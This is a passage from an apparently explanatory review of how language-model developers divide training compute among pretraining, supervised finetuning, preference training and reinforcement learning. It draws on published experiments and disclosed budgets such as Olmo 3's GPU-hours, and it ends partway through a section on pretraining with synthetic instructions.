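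Training on combined problems seems to help. In *Composition-RL* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model trained on linked pairs of problems solved 69% of problems linked in threes, compared with 40% for a model trained on single problems. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After RL, models could handle more numbers than the training games had used and wrote expressions with structures that weren't in the training data.

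The effect can even go in opposite directions on different tests of the same model. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used RL to train 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 and 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 models on 48,000 mathematics problems. Most often, pass@1 rose and pass@1024 fell, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, RL raised the Qwen model's pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%.

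They also compared the strategies in 16 answers to each of 240 questions. After RL, the Qwen model used fewer strategies per question (2.66 on average, down from 3.24), but 12.7% of its answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16. On one coding question, every base answer compared all the pairs directly, while 11 of the 16 RL answers used a faster binary search. The base model might have used binary search in a larger sample, so this doesn't prove that the strategy came from RL.

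The chess models offer a closer view, because the researchers could calculate the probability of every legal move. They examined a 50-million-parameter model before and after RL:

- On easy puzzles, RL mostly raised the probability of correct moves that the model already favored.
- On hard puzzles, it more often lifted a correct move from below 5% into the model's top three.
- Also on hard puzzles, it more often strengthened a wrong move that the model already preferred.

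RL did more than sharpen existing preferences, but some of what it added was wrong. If RL had only sharpened them, raising all the old probabilities to some power and rescaling them should reproduce the new ones. The best single power explained only 17% of the change.

These results are less contradictory than the papers' titles suggest. A model that has a 1% chance of finding a correct move will rarely play it in ordinary play, but has a 72% chance of finding it at least once in 128 tries. Researchers who sample 16 answers may therefore conclude that RL discovered the move, while those who sample 128 may conclude that the model could already find it. The evidence fits the view that RL makes a model much more likely to produce solutions it rarely finds, but helps little with problems it never solves.

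The best split therefore depends on how people will use the model. An assistant normally gives one answer, so pass@1 matters most, and a large gain in reliability justifies using compute on RL even if the model learns nothing new from it. Pass@128 matters when a program can check 128 attempts and keep a correct one, as in searching for a proof. In the chess experiments, RL barely changed pass@16 for the larger models, and more pretraining was often the better way to raise it.

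### When both stages run out of gains

*EvoLM* (Qi, Nie and colleagues, 2025) trained more than 100 models from scratch, most with 1 or 4 billion parameters. After general pretraining, the models in the table below trained on another 50 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text, followed by SFT and then RL with verifiable rewards, each on 100,000 problems. The table shows the average share of problems solved in one attempt on two mathematics tests.

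| Parameters | General pretraining tokens | After SFT | After SFT and RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 80 billion | 12.1% | 18.0% |
| 1 billion | 160 billion | 12.8% | 17.5% |
| 1 billion | 320 billion | 14.1% | 20.1% |
| 4 billion | 80 billion | 11.3% | 15.7% |
| 4 billion | 160 billion | 22.0% | 27.8% |

The researchers conclude that pretraining stops helping much beyond about 80 to 160 tokens per parameter. Some scores on other kinds of reasoning fell after that, which may be another case of overtraining. RL added between 4.4 and 6.0 points in every row, and the gain did not clearly grow with longer pretraining. This fits poorly with the steeper slopes that Shen and colleagues found, although doubling the tokens should change the slope only slightly, and noise could easily hide such a small change.

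The table also seems to contradict their finding about Chinchilla. The 1-billion-parameter model with 320 billion tokens and the 4-billion-parameter model with 80 billion used the same amount of compute in general pretraining. The larger model, which had the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, did worse. But it also did worse than a 1-billion-parameter model trained on the same 80 billion tokens. This is odd because a larger model normally learns at least as much from the same text. The larger model's run may have been unlucky or poorly tuned, so its result is weak evidence for training small models far beyond the Chinchilla ratio.

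RL also had limits. Most of its gains came within four to eight passes over 100,000 problems, or from 50,000 to 100,000 different problems. Beyond four passes, pass@16 fell sharply, even though the share of correct answers kept rising on problems the model could solve. With 350,000 or more problems, the models started writing answers too long for their context window, and scores collapsed. Khatri and colleagues ran far more RL without such a collapse, partly because they cut off overlong reasoning, so these limits probably come more from the training recipe than from RL in general.

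RL tended to help more when pretraining included more mathematical text, though scores levelled off at around 32 billion tokens of it. When pretraining included none, RL sometimes left the model worse than SFT alone on measures that use several answers.

Qi and colleagues also divided 100,000 problems between SFT and RL. On mathematics, accuracy rose with the SFT share up to about 70,000 problems. On other kinds of reasoning, the best of the five splits gave 10,000 to SFT and 90,000 to RL. Developers should therefore lean towards SFT for a specialist model and towards RL if they want skills to carry over.

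### What if the amount of SFT can change too?

The chess study kept SFT fixed, which may exaggerate how much compute RL should get as budgets grow. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* varies all three stages in a network simple enough to analyze with equations. Pretraining again takes the largest share. The best RL share first rises with the total budget and then falls, because compute is eventually better used on a longer SFT stage.

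In the model's RL stage, a learner gets a reward only if it makes every decision in a sequence correctly. If there are six decisions and each is right with probability P, the chance of a reward is P⁶, which is about 5% when P is 60% and 53% when P is 90%. SFT gives feedback on every decision, so it works from the start, but its labels contain errors. A modest amount of SFT gets the learner past the stage where rewards are rare. In this model, more SFT also raises the level that RL finally reaches.

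The researchers also saw the early part of this pattern in a real model. A 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 that went straight to RL on grade-school mathematics scored near zero for a while, whereas copies given SFT before RL improved quickly. The later fall in the RL share was found only in a linear network where SFT labels cost nothing, so a developer who pays for demonstrations would switch back to SFT later, if at all.

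### Why equal FLOPs are not equal cost

Shen and colleagues measured budgets in FLOPs because running time depends on software and hardware as well as the method. But developers pay for running time, and RL takes more of it per FLOP because generating answers one token at a time leaves chips partly idle, and some chips sit idle while others finish long answers.

The chess runs suggest how large the difference can be. For the 50-million-parameter model, 2,000 steps of RL took about 160 GPU-hours on Nvidia H200 chips. Each step covered 256 puzzles with eight attempts each, so the model made about 4.1 million attempts of up to 3,072 tokens. By the standard estimate, this required at most about 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, or 10 trillion operations per second on each chip. An H200 can perform nearly 1,000 trillion, so the run used at most about 1% of the available capacity. Such a small model would also use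 a chip poorly in pretraining. Large models use chips better in both stages, but a gap between the stages remains.

Better software can make reinforcement learning use GPU time more efficiently. Khatri and colleagues, who measured compute in GPU-hours instead of FLOPs, compared two ways of sharing work between the chips that write answers and the chips that update the model. Training reached nearly the same performance ceiling much sooner when both groups of chips worked continuously, because they spent less time waiting.

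A FLOP count leaves out some of the work of reinforcement learning. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) lists computing rewards and running environments alongside generation and updates. Training a coding model, for example, requires a fresh copy of a software project for each attempt, as well as running the project's tests.

Two RL runs with equal FLOPs can use them very differently. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) points out that the same budget can train a small model for many steps or a large one for few, and that scoring answers with a learned judge leaves less compute for training than scoring them with a simple rule. A run also has to balance sampling enough new answers against making enough updates to learn from them.

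A developer who wants to apply the chess results should treat 20% to 28% as RL's rough share of the compute bill, rather than of the FLOPs. The rule for the best split also works in dollars because, at any fixed price, 1% more money buys 1% more compute. Suppose that a FLOP costs four times as much in RL as in pretraining. If the gains from each stage stay about the same, RL should still get about 25% of the money, which would buy only about 8% of the total FLOPs. Giving RL 25% of the FLOPs would take 57% of the money, which would be too much.

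## What do developers now spend on each stage?

Many developers publish how much text they pretrained on, but few publish how much compute they used for each later stage. The most complete record covers Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) lists the GPU-hours for every stage. Post-training took about 9% of the GPU-hours used to develop the larger reasoning model, Think, and about 2% of those used to develop Instruct, which answers without reasoning first.

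### Where Olmo 3's compute went

The table gives thousands of GPU-hours on Nvidia H100 chips. Think and Instruct share a base model and a first round of SFT, and both columns include the full GPU-hours for these shared stages. The last column covers both model sizes and all versions, along with experiments and failed runs. In this and later tables, an asterisk marks figures calculated from the published ones.

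| Stage | 32B Think | 32B Instruct | Whole project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1,050 | 1,050 | 4,074 |
| Mid-training and long-context training | 53 | 53 | 2,481 |
| SFT | 18 | 19 | 300 |
| DPO | 0.7 | 0.8 | 67 |
| Reinforcement learning | 96 | 6 | 1,413 |
| Post-training share* | 9% | 2% | 21% |

The 9% for Think is probably too low. Its RL hours correspond to about 18 days on the team's 224 GPUs, but *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch et al., 2025) describes a run of about 5 days that was later extended by 21. Counting all 26 days would raise the post-training share to about 13%. Scores were still rising when the team ended the longer run for lack of compute, so the best share may be higher. RL alone accounts for 8% to 11% of the GPU-hours, well under the 20% to 28% suggested by the chess experiments.

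RL used only about 0.5% as many FLOPs as pretraining. The model trained on about 18.7 billion tokens of its own answers. Writing and learning from them took roughly 8N operations per token, where N is the number of parameters, or 4.8 × 10²¹ FLOPs in total, compared with 1.1 × 10²⁴ for pretraining. The true RL figure is somewhat higher, because the team discarded groups of answers that had all earned the same reward. Yet RL took 9% as many GPU-hours as pretraining, so each GPU-hour of RL did only about a twentieth as much arithmetic. In one typical run, the chips that updated the model worked for 125 seconds of each 1,000-second step and otherwise waited for new answers. The 7-billion-parameter Think model first took about 15 days of RL, and the team later repeated the run in 6 days with better code.

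Experiments and failed runs took 82% of the project's GPU-hours. The final DPO runs took fewer than 2,000 GPU-hours, while the trials before them took about 65,000. Ettinger and colleagues explain that they had to run each stage several times to find good settings because post-training, especially RL, has less theory behind it than pretraining. Testing reasoning models is also slow, and took 10% to 20% of the compute during development of the 7-billion-parameter recipe.

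These totals exclude the computing used to generate synthetic data. The team did that on a separate supercomputer with AMD chips, whose hours aren't comparable with H100 hours. Morrison and colleagues estimate that generating the data emitted 675 tonnes of carbon dioxide, slightly more than the 647 tonnes from all the final training runs. The data went into SFT, DPO and the selection of RL problems, so a developer without ready-made data will need to budget more than 9% for post-training.

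### What each stage added

Ettinger and colleagues tested the 32-billion-parameter model after every stage. The first table shows the base model's scores, with the mathematics and code scores each averaged over several tests.

| After this stage | Tokens in the stage | GPU-hours | Mathematics | Code | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.5 trillion | 1,050,000 | 48.4 | 29.8 | 71.7 |
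| Mid-training | 200 billion, in two runs | 29,000 | 69.7 | 39.7 | 76.9 |
| Long-context training | 100 billion | 23,000 | 61.4 | 39.7 | 76.2 |

Mid-training added 21 points in mathematics and used less than 3% as many GPU-hours as pretraining. Part of the gain probably comes from familiarity, since the mid-training text contains many mathematics and coding problems like those in the tests. Experiments with mid-training and data mixtures used about 2.4 million GPU-hours across the project, more than 80 times what the 32-billion-parameter model's own mid-training took. Long-context training then lowered the mathematics score by 8 points but let the model handle about 65,000 tokens at once, up from about 8,000.

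The second table covers post-training. LiveCodeBench tests programming, IFBench precise instructions and AlpacaEval general chat.

| Stage | GPU-hours | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | IFBench | MMLU | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think: SFT | 18,000 | 66.2 | 75.8 | 37.0 | 85.3 | 69.1 |
| Think: DPO | 700 | 70.7 | 81.9 | 34.4 | 85.2 | 78.6 |
| Think: RL, 5 days | 27,000* | 72.5 | 83.5 | 47.6 | 85.4 | 74.2 |
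| Think: RL, 21 more days | 113,000* | 78.1 | 83.3 | 68.1 | 86.4 | 69.1 |
| Instruct: further SFT | 600 | 8.2 | 35.4 | 29.7 | 79.0 | 42.2 |
| Instruct: DPO | 800 | 23.3 | 49.6 | 36.3 | 81.9 | 69.7 |
| Instruct: RL | 5,700 | 57.9 | 54.7 | 39.7 | 80.9 | 59.8 |

DPO was the best value by a wide margin. The final DPO run for Instruct raised its AlpacaEval score by 27 points and cost about $1,600 at $2 per GPU-hour, the price Ettinger and colleagues use. RL produced the largest gains in competition mathematics and in following precise instructions, but it lowered both models' AlpacaEval scores, eventually cancelling Think's whole gain from DPO. The 34-point rise on IFBench may overstate the general improvement, because some of the RL prompts used constraints from a training set made to accompany that benchmark.

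For each prompt in Think's DPO stage, the team paired a preferred response from Qwen3 32B with a rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B, assuming that the larger model's answer is usually better. This required no human labels and no judge to compare the responses, although Instruct's data also included pairs judged by a language model. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, the contrast between the responses mattered more than the preferred responses themselves. The model averaged 70.3 over ten benchmarks before the test, 72.9 after DPO on the pairs, and 64.5 after further SFT on the preferred responses instead. It had apparently already learned all it could from imitating answers of that quality.

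Another test on the smaller model measured how well DPO and RL can substitute for each other. The average score was 70.1 after SFT alone, 72.7 after SFT and DPO, 71.9 after SFT and RL, and 74.1 after SFT, DPO and then RL. These are single runs, so a one-point difference may be noise, but skipping DPO did at least as much harm as skipping RL, which takes more compute.

Little of this RL is RLHF in the original sense. About 80% of Think's RL prompts were mathematics, coding or precise-instruction tasks that a program can check. The other 20% were general chat, and an unmodified Qwen3 32B scored the answers, so the team trained no reward model on human preferences. Some developers still use a separate RLHF stage, such as the one NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes, which follows SFT and RL with verifiable rewards.

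### Budgets of other open models

*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a much larger model from NVIDIA. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token.

| | Olmo 3 7B Think | Olmo 3.1 32B Think | Nemotron 3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 7 billion | 32 billion | 550 billion, 55 billion used per token |
| Pretraining tokens | 5.9 trillion | 5.5 trillion | 20 trillion |
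| Mid-training tokens | 100 billion | 200 billion | Last 5 trillion of the 20, on higher-quality text |
| Long-context tokens | 50 billion | 100 billion | 33 billion |
| SFT | 2.27 million examples | 2.25 million examples | Up to 70 billion tokens* |
| Preference pairs for DPO | Up to 200,000 | Up to 200,000 | No DPO stage |
| RL | 105,000 prompts | 105,000 prompts | Batches of 8,192, with 16 attempts per prompt |
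| Post-training share of GPU-hours | 5%* | 9% to 13%* | Not calculable from these figures |

The SFT data for the larger Olmo model contain about 22 billion tokens, equal to 0.4% of its pretraining text, and the proportion for Nemotron 3 Ultra is about the same. Olmo's SFT set is about 35,000 times larger than InstructGPT's demonstrations, which contained about 620,000 tokens. Other language models wrote the responses in Olmo's set, most of which include long reasoning.

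Token counts for the finished model don't include much of Nemotron 3 Ultra's post-training. Alongside the main model's RL stage, NVIDIA trained more than ten specialist versions for skills such as software engineering, search and office work. The main model then wrote answers in each field, and the matching specialist graded them token by token. NVIDIA ran this cycle twice, and some specialists had their own SFT and RL stages.

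DeepSeek reportedly spent more than a tenth as much on post-training V3.2 as on pretraining it, a ratio in the same range as Olmo 3 Think's.

Developers who start from someone else's model divide their compute very differently. In two projects, RL took about 85% of the new training compute, excluding failed attempts. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), on adapting open models to Cantonese, reports 1,697 GPU-hours for its main RL stage and 327 for continued pretraining, SFT and preference training together. Failed attempts took another 775. In *Glasseek* (2026), turning the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 into a search agent took 240 GPU-hours of SFT and 1,536 of RL. The agent made only 12,800 attempts during RL, each using about seven minutes of GPU time.

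SFT budgets vary even between models of the same size. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) describes SU-01, a 30-billion-parameter model trained on 338,000 SFT examples and 25,000 RL prompts. It compares SU-01 with Nemotron-Cascade 2, a model of the same size that used about 26.6 million SFT examples, nearly 80 times as many. SU-01 was built for olympiad problems, while the Nemotron data also cover chat, tool use and software engineering, so much of the difference comes from covering more kinds of tasks.

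### What is known about closed laboratories

For companies that keep their models closed, the available evidence is mostly financial. Morrison and colleagues cite an estimate by Denain and Wu, of Epoch AI, that final training runs account for 10% to 23% of research and development compute spending at three major AI companies. Olmo 3's figure of 18% falls within that range, although its models are far smaller, which suggests that heavy spending on experiments is normal at every scale. The estimate doesn't separate pretraining from RL, so we can't tell from it whether RL accounts for 10% of a final run at these companies or half of it. A company's announcement that it has scaled up RL doesn't help either, unless it also gives the pretraining compute.

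### Why developers train small models on so much text

Developers now train small open models on far more tokens per parameter than the Chinchilla rule of about 20. The table adds *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) and the three Trinity models from the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026).

| Model | Parameters | Used per token | Pretraining tokens | Tokens per parameter* | Tokens per parameter used* |
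|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity Nano | 6 billion | 1 billion | 10 trillion | 1,700 | 10,000 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 7 billion | 7 billion | 5.9 trillion | 840 | 840 |
| Trinity Mini | 26 billion | 3 billion | 10 trillion | 380 | 3,300 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 32 billion | 32 billion | 5.5 trillion | 170 | 170 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 120 billion | 12 billion | 25 trillion | 210 | 2,100 |
| Trinity Large | 400 billion | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 43 | 1,300 |
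| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 billion | 55 billion | 20 trillion | 36 | 360 |

How far the largest models depart from DeepMind's rule of 20 training tokens per parameter depends on which parameters are counted. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies the rule to all 671 billion parameters of DeepSeek-V3 and gets 13.4 trillion tokens, close to the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek used. But compute per token depends on the parameters in use, and by that count every model in the table far exceeds 20 tokens per parameter. DeepMind derived the rule from models that use all their parameters for every token, so it doesn't show which count is right for models that use only some of them.

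Unexpected problems can also change these budgets. Nemotron 3 Ultra's training became unstable at around 16 trillion tokens. NVIDIA found that lowering the learning rate early avoided the problem, and shortened the planned run to 20 trillion tokens.

The main reason for overtraining is the cost of running the model afterwards. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* works through a case in which a developer uses 1 unit of compute on training and 100 on answering users. Suppose that ten times more training allows a model that is ten times cheaper to run and just as good. The total then falls from 101 units to 20. More generally, if multiplying training compute by 10^β lets the developer divide running compute by 10^α at equal quality, the cheapest plan satisfies

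training share of total compute = α ÷ (α + β)

If multiplying training compute by some factor divides running compute by the same factor, training and running should each get half of the total. Overtraining is one of several ways to trade training compute for running compute. According to figures that Epoch AI cites, using about 16 times as much training compute can cut running compute by a factor of up to about five (1.2 orders of magnitude for 0.7). At that average rate, training should get 37% of the total. The trade gets worse as the model shrinks, and the calculation assumes the developer knows in advance how much people will use the model.

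The compute used to train the 8-billion-parameter model in the earlier example could have trained a better model with 77 billion parameters. But generating 10 trillion tokens of answers would take about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOPs with the smaller model, less than a quarter of the training compute, and about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs with the larger one, more than twice the training compute. OpenAI was generating about 100 billion tokens a day when Epoch AI made its calculation, which adds up to 10 trillion in 100 days.

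The cost of running a model now matters during training too. Most of the cost of RL comes from generating answers, so a smaller model also makes RL, synthetic data and testing cheaper.

### One base model, many versions

The 9% and 2% shares count all of pretraining toward a single finished model, but the Olmo team built Think, Instruct and several experimental versions on its base models. If ten models with Think's post-training shared one 32-billion-parameter base, post-training would take about half of the combined GPU-hours. With ten models like Instruct, it would take about 19%. Even so, a developer who plans many versions has a reason to put more compute into the base than would be best for a single model, because a better base improves every version, whereas further finetuning normally improves only one.

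Finetuned models can also share training stages. The Olmo team started training its Instruct model from the Think model's SFT checkpoint. In a 7-billion-parameter test version, this raised the average score by 3.3 points over starting from the base model.

Reusing an existing model can also replace part of pretraining. According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA trained each of these models for 1 trillion tokens with the next-larger Nemotron 3 model as its teacher. For the Super model, that is 4% of the text used for its predecessor. By the standard estimates, the stage took about a tenth of the predecessor's pretraining compute, including the compute for running the teacher.

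People and data can easily cost more than the final finetuning runs. The training specific to Instruct took about 7,100 GPU-hours, or $14,000 at $2 an hour. Lambert describes a $500,000 contract for preference data as a smaller purchase, but it would cost 35 times as much as that training. Ettinger and colleagues list 30 core contributors. Assuming $200,000 each, a year of their work would cost $6 million, more than twice the $2.75 million they give for training and evaluating the first 32-billion-parameter Think model. The gap is much smaller when experiments are included. At the same hourly price, all the project's post-training, including trials, comes to about $3.6 million, and the whole project to nearly $17 million.

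### What public documents leave out

The division between pretraining and post-training now depends partly on how developers label the stages. Olmo 3's mid-training text, for example, includes instructions and worked reasoning. Counting that stage as post-training would raise Olmo 3 Think's post-training share from 9% to 12%.

When a model is trained on synthetic data from other companies' models, its developer's accounts understate the full cost of producing it. Olmo 3 was trained on answers from Qwen and DeepSeek models, and Nemotron 3 Ultra on answers from models by DeepSeek, OpenAI and other companies. The companies that built those models paid for the pretraining, post-training and human labels behind the answers, and no developer's own accounts show how much of that spending its model benefited from.

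Disclosed budgets also can't show whether a developer chose a good split. The Olmo team pretrained one 32-billion-parameter base model, and its records show how much each stage added in the order the team used. To find out whether half the pretraining and five times the RL would have produced a better assistant, the team would have to pretrain a second base model, which would cost about another million dollars.

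## Does it help to put instructions and feedback into pretraining?

Pretraining and SFT use nearly the same loss, so they differ mainly in what text the model trains on and when. A developer can move demonstrations from the SFT set into the pretraining corpus, as the Olmo team did in mid-training. Developers can also add preference scores to the corpus, or start reinforcement learning from a base model that is far from finished. Testing whether earlier is better requires comparing data added early with the same amount of the same data added later, and few experiments so far do this cleanly.

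### Preference scores from the first token

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, scored every sentence of a pretraining corpus and let the model see the result. Their best method, conditional training, puts a marker in front of each sentence, which means "good" if the score is above a threshold and "bad" if it is below. The loss becomes

loss = −log p(c₁, x₁, c₂, x₂, …)

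where xᵢ is a sentence (or a line of code) and cᵢ is its marker. When someone later uses the model, the developer starts the text with the "good" marker. The model can therefore learn facts and grammar from bad sentences without imitating them. Removing the bad documents also lowered the amount of unwanted text, but on two of the three tasks it hurt general ability more than any other method.

The models had 124 million parameters and were trained on 3.3 billion tokens. The three aims were to avoid offensive text, to avoid revealing personal information and to follow the Python style guide. For offensive text, the average probability of toxicity that a classifier assigned to each sample fell from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Conditional training roughly matched ordinary pretraining on tests of language understanding but did worse at writing working programs.

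The late version started from an ordinary model trained on half or nine tenths of the same text and added the markers only for the rest. On personal information, where lower is better, the model with markers throughout scored 0.0013. Adding them for only the last half gave 0.0018, and for only the last tenth, 0.0023.

The amount and order of the text stayed the same, but the model with markers throughout saw twice or ten times as many of them, so the experiment can't separate the effect of starting early from the effect of having more feedback. In practice this may not matter much, because scoring sentences takes little compute. By the standard estimates, a scorer a tenth the size of the model adds about 3% to pretraining compute.

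A bigger limitation is that no person judged the models' text. Classifiers and rule-based programs supplied the scores, and the same programs graded the results. The late method was supervised finetuning. Korbak and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, but left it out because it did worse. Their results are good evidence that feedback in pretraining can keep a model from learning unwanted behavior, but they provide little evidence on whether it can replace RLHF in teaching a model to give helpful answers.

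### Reasoning examples, early or late

Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025), in *Front-Loading Reasoning*, ran a much larger test with worked solutions. They pretrained four models with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens each. One was trained only on general text, which already included some mathematics and code. For the others, a fifth of the tokens came from reasoning examples in question-and-answer form. The two sources of these examples were a small set of 1.2 million long, carefully chosen solutions and a large, varied set of 336 billion tokens. All the models in the table then had SFT on the small set. The tests after SFT were harder, so the two columns can't be compared.

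| Reasoning data in pretraining | Average after pretraining | Average after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 29.9 |
| None, with twice as much SFT | 52.7 | 34.0 |
| Small, high-quality set | 55.0 | 37.3 |
| Large, varied set | 64.1 | 46.7 |
| Both sets | 64.1 | 51.0 |

The researchers conclude that a model can't catch up through SFT, but they tested this by doubling the SFT from 4.8 million examples, which adds much less than moving the missing data to a later stage would. The small set has only 1.2 million examples, so the extra SFT probably meant more passes over the same solutions. The model that caught up least had also never trained on the large, varied set. The second and third rows are the closest to a like-for-like comparison, because both models trained only on the small set, and there the early data added about 3 points. The other 9 to 14 points come partly from more and broader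 data.

The paper reports a gain of 7.4 points from doubling the SFT, not 4, because it starts from a score of 26.6. That score appears to be the baseline's average over several SFT datasets, including worse ones.

The advantage lasted through RL with verifiable rewards but did not grow, although Akter and colleagues report that it did. Averaged over the same eight tests, the lead was 20.8 points after SFT and 18.7 after RL. The final scores were 56.7 for the model with both sets and 37.9 for the one with none. On the 2024 AIME, they scored 45% and 12%.

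The large, varied reasoning data that worked in pretraining did not work in SFT. Models that had reasoning data in pretraining averaged 45.0 after SFT on the small, high-quality set, but only 31.5 after SFT on the large, varied one. Doubling the varied SFT data left the average unchanged and lowered the mathematics score by 5 points. A developer with many demonstrations of uneven quality should therefore probably put them into pretraining and save the best ones for SFT.

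Two studies of mid-training also found that early gains last. *PRISM* (2026) covered six model families and found that mid-training added 14 to 18 points to the average score on six benchmarks, and later RL added another 8 to 12. Without mid-training, RL left most of the models near zero on AIME. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), a model with extra mid-training fixed 63.2% of a set of software problems after SFT, compared with 61.2% without it. The lead was still about 2 points after 20 steps of RL, but that run was too short to show whether mid-training makes RL itself more effective.

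### How early can reinforcement learning start?

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, a fifth of them mathematics, and tried RL with verifiable rewards on checkpoints along the way. At the checkpoint at 4 billion tokens, a fifth of the Chinchilla-optimal amount, RL already raised the share of GSM8K problems solved in one attempt from about 2% to about 18%.

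From 10 billion tokens on, RL alone matched SFT followed by RL, and it beat SFT alone on single attempts. Every method used the same problems, but RL used only the final answers, while SFT used one worked solution per problem. When SFT used all the solutions in the dataset, about 23 per problem, SFT followed by RL did best on single attempts, and SFT alone did best with 8 or 32 attempts. Early RL therefore looks most useful to a developer who has many checkable answers but few worked solutions.

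These results are less reliable for the earliest checkpoints. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some runs failed to improve, depending on the random seed, and the reported scores exclude those runs. The researchers also trained each method until it stopped improving, so the methods used different amounts of compute. The study therefore can't show that early RL uses less compute to reach the same result.

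On harder, competition-style problems, RL on the base model fell behind SFT. A larger base model, with 4 billion parameters, scored higher, but RL improved it no more than it had improved the smaller one. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning to the small model's pretraining made RL much more effective, enough to match SFT. Zhang, Neubig and Yue similarly found that RL failed on artificial word problems in settings that pretraining had barely covered.

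SFT on mathematics lowered scores on six general benchmarks by 4 to 8 points on average, while RL barely changed them. RL raised pass@32 when applied to the base model but lowered it slightly when applied after SFT, so Bansal and colleagues blame SFT for the narrowing that other researchers have attributed to RL. They may be right about these models, but Yue and colleagues reported that RL's advantage over the base model reversed at 128 attempts, and 32 may be too few to show this.

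A compromise is to average an SFT update and an RL update at every step. This gave the best pass@32 of any method that used one solution per problem, and it preserved general ability, but it lowered the score on single attempts.

These runs show how early RL can start, but because they all ended with post-training, they don't show whether a model would keep the benefit if the developer then went back to pretraining.

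### Adding questions to the documents

Demonstrations are scarce compared with web text, so a developer who wants billions of tokens of them has to generate them. Cheng, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Pre-Training*, finetuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to generate about five instruction-response pairs from a passage. They ran it on a fifth of a 100-billion-token web corpus, which produced 200 million pairs containing about 10 billion tokens. They then pretrained a new model on data that included each of these passages followed by its pairs.

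With the same total number of training tokens, adding instruction-response pairs raised the average over nine benchmarks from 45.1 to 46.6 for a model with 500 million parameters and from 48.6 to 49.7 for one with 1.3 billion. The paper also reports that the smaller model nearly matched Pythia-1B, which was trained on three times as much text. That comparison overstates the benefit of the pairs, because even without them the 500-million-parameter model equalled BLOOM-1.1B, another older model, which was trained on 341 billion tokens.

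The compute was also unequal, even though the token counts were equal. To generate the pairs, the Mistral model had to read about 20 billion tokens and write 10 billion, which takes at least 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs by the standard estimate. Pretraining the smaller model took about 3 × 10²⁰. If a developer reuses the pairs for many models, or for a much larger one, generating them takes up a smaller share of the total compute.

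Cheng and colleagues then gave both versions of the smaller model the same instruction tuning. The version that had seen pairs in pretraining soon pulled ahead on MMLU and kept improving, even though GPT-4 rated only 77.5% of the synthetic responses in the general corpus as accurate.

They also continued training Llama-3-8B on text from two specialist fields. The table shows average scores on tests from each field.

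| Continued training | Biomedicine | Finance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6 | 70.1 |
| General instructions | 58.6 | 73.3 |
| General instructions and plain specialist text | 58.4 | 72.0 |
| General instructions and specialist text with added pairs | 61.3 | 74.7 |

Adding plain specialist text gave no improvement over general instructions alone, but the same kind of text helped when it was paired with questions and answers. For a company that wants to adapt an open model to its own documents, this result is more useful than the small gains from pretraining from scratch.

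### How much of the mix should be instructions?

In *Comprehensive Study of Bilingual and Multi-category Instruction Pre-training*, Kodama and Oda (2026) continued training four base models with 1 to 2 billion parameters on mixtures of plain text and instruction data in English and Japanese, varying the proportion of instruction data. They then gave every model the same SFT on about a million examples and used GPT-4o to grade the answers on MT-Bench.

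More instruction data generally helped, both before and after SFT. The largest gain came from raising its share from zero to 20%, and scores levelled off once the share reached around 80%. The 80% figure applies to a late stage that resembles mid-training, not to a whole pretraining corpus, because the base models had already been trained on between 2 and 18 trillion tokens of mostly ordinary text.

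The balance of tasks mattered little as long as no single task dominated the instruction data. Devoting half the data to coding, mathematics, reasoning or general requests changed Qwen2.5's English score by about 0.1 points out of 10 compared with an even split. Using only coding data lowered the score from 5.5 to 4.6. Later SFT continued to improve mathematics and reasoning, but coding ability depended mostly on the earlier stage, so a developer who cares about code should include coding data early.

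Skills carried over only partly between English and Japanese. All four models got clearly worse at general requests in Japanese when the instructions were only in English, and they did worse at reasoning in English when the instructions were only in Japanese. A moderate share of Japanese instructions slightly improved the English scores of three models.

### FineInstructions: pretraining on nothing but answers

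Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026), in *FineInstructions*, went further and replaced the documents altogether. Their models pretrain only on instructions and answers, which a series of smaller models extracts from an ordinary web corpus:

- Templates: the researchers collected about 21.5 million real queries from chat logs, search engines and forums. After filtering, a 1-billion-parameter model turned about 18 million of them into templates by replacing specific details with labelled blanks.
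- Matching: a search model compared each document with descriptions of the templates and picked six that the document could both fill in and answer. It looked at five regions of the document separately, so that the questions wouldn't all concern the opening.
- Answers: a 3-billion-parameter model filled in the blanks and found the relevant passage. At least 80% of each answer had to be copied from the document. To save compute, the model marked only the start and end of a passage, and a program copied the rest.
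- Filtering: a judge model scored each pair from 1 to 5, and only pairs with a 4 or 5 stayed in the dataset.

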